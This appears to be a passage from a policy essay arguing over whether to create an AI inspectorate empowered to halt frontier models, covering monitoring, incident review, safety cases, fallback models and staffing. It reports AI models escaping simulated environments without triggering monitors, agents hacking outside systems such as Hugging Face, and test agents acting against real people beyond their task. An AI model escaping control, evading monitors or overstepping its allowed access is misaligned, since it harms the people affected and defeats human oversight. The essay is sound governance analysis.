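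AISI's work also casts doubt on monitoring, one of the most obvious remedies for a notice to require. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated environment, Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64% of runs. In 45% of the attempts it did carry out, it escaped without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Undetected escapes therefore made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor could see only the model's actions, not its reasoning, and the developer's safeguards were off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, so monitoring is still worth requiring. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected, so a notice that specified today's monitor might soon be out of date.

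Incident reports avoid the problem of artificial tests, but a company may not know about all its incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had got into outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic missed a fourth case and then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 90 working years to read them. An inspector would therefore need AI to check such records, preferably not only the model under investigation.

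A safety case would help by giving the inspector specific claims to check. Even after the July incident, OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated". If the company had made that claim in a safety case, an inspector who learned in May that agents were reaching the internet could have shown that the claim was wrong without running any tests. The law could make it an offence to operate without an adequate safety case. The inspector would then only have to show that the safety case had a serious gap, rather than prove how dangerous the model was. That would suit a technology that nobody can measure well, though an overcautious official could always find another gap.

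### The harm a stop can do

Stopping a model may harm people who depend on it. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that AI agents are becoming part of banking, power and water systems, and that a compulsory off switch would give attackers a new weakness to exploit. The objection about dependence is strong, but the one about attackers is weaker for hosted models, because their developers can already turn them off.

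A stop can also push users towards a more dangerous product. In the invented example, Alder's fault produces about 600 dangerous answers a month. Suppose the inspector bans the feature, and half the parents turn to a rival chatbot that makes a similar error once in every 200 answers. The ban would then raise the total to 750 dangerous answers a month. The inspector could avoid this by letting version 4.1 answer the questions, or by requiring Alder to direct parents to a pharmacist.

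Delaying a ban gives people time to prepare but leaves them exposed to the danger. Ten more days of Alder's feature would mean about another 200 dangerous answers, to preserve a convenience that most parents could do without. A delay would be easier to justify for a hospital that used a faulty model to decide which patients to see first and had no other system ready. The inspector could make doctors check every decision for a week and ban the model after that.

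A fallback model makes an immediate stop much safer. Hugging Face needed one in July, when it tried to investigate an attack on its systems using hosted models, whose safeguards could not distinguish the company from an attacker. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware to reconstruct about 17,600 events. No official could have cut off that copy, which made it a good fallback but is also why open-weight models are difficult to regulate.

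Most hospitals and water companies could not switch to another AI model at short notice. British banks already have to plan for losing an important supplier, and regulators could require other essential services to do the same for AI. These services would have to test the fallback in advance, since a model that performs well on its own may fail when connected to software designed for a different model.

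Withdrawing a model can also upset people who liked using it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the older model's manner, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. OpenAI had made the change by choice, and the new model was more capable. An official considering a sudden withdrawal should expect some distress even when another model can do the same work.

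### Staff and access

An AI inspectorate would need people to test models, investigate computer security, analyse huge sets of records and assess safety cases, and lawyers to draft notices. A rough estimate for six developers might start with six people for each, or 36. Keeping two specialists on call at all hours would take about 11 more, if each covered 30 of the 168 hours in a week. Adding 30 people for testing and records and 15 for law, security and management would bring the total to 92. This is small for a national regulator, but more than twice the size of the EU's evaluation unit when enforcement began.

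Recruiting inspectors would be harder than funding their posts, because they could usually earn far more at the companies they inspected. They would also need a large computing budget. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and the speed of development are already putting pressure on the researchers who test frontier models.

Testing itself can also be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designed the tests. On 1 October AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had met the conditions and could resume most of the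 work. The pause and its conditions were much like a well-drafted prohibition notice, except that AISI imposed them on itself and judged its own compliance.

Inspectors would need a legal right to see unreleased models, internal records and safety cases, and to question staff. AISI relies on companies' cooperation. In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). Companies can also limit what invited investigators examine. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the July incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). This excluded the warnings in May and June, which matter most for deciding when someone should have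 intervened.

### Whether to create an inspectorate

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, argues that governments should give officials this much discretion only where three conditions hold: no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim is important enough to justify the risk of trusting officials, and supervision could achieve it. It concludes that all three hold for frontier AI developers.

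The July incident supports the first condition. Detailed rules would probably not have anticipated agents sending each other messages through shared software, and a lawsuit could only have come after the damage. An inspector with access to the records might have stopped the tests in June. If frontier models could cause a catastrophe, the second condition is easy to accept, provided that the inspectorate had to give written reasons and allow independent appeals, both of which were missing from the order against Fable 5.

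The third condition is the most doubtful. OpenAI's own staff saw the warnings and misjudged them, and outsiders with less knowledge might have done the same. But inspectors would not be under pressure to finish the test or release the model. They would also see incidents at every developer, and could warn one company about a problem they had found at another.

A new inspectorate could also damage arrangements that already work. Developers give AISI early access to models partly because it cannot punish them, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it is not seeking to mandate requirements. If AISI could serve notices, companies might share only what the law required. Britain could keep AISI as a source of technical advice and give the power to serve notices to a separate body, such as HSE, which has half a century of experience with notices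 but little with frontier models. The inspectors would still need some information from AISI, though, and developers would soon realise this.

The argument for an inspectorate is strongest in the United States, where most leading developers work. British inspectors could restrict the use of a hosted model in Britain, but they could not enter a laboratory in San Francisco and stop a test before a model escaped.
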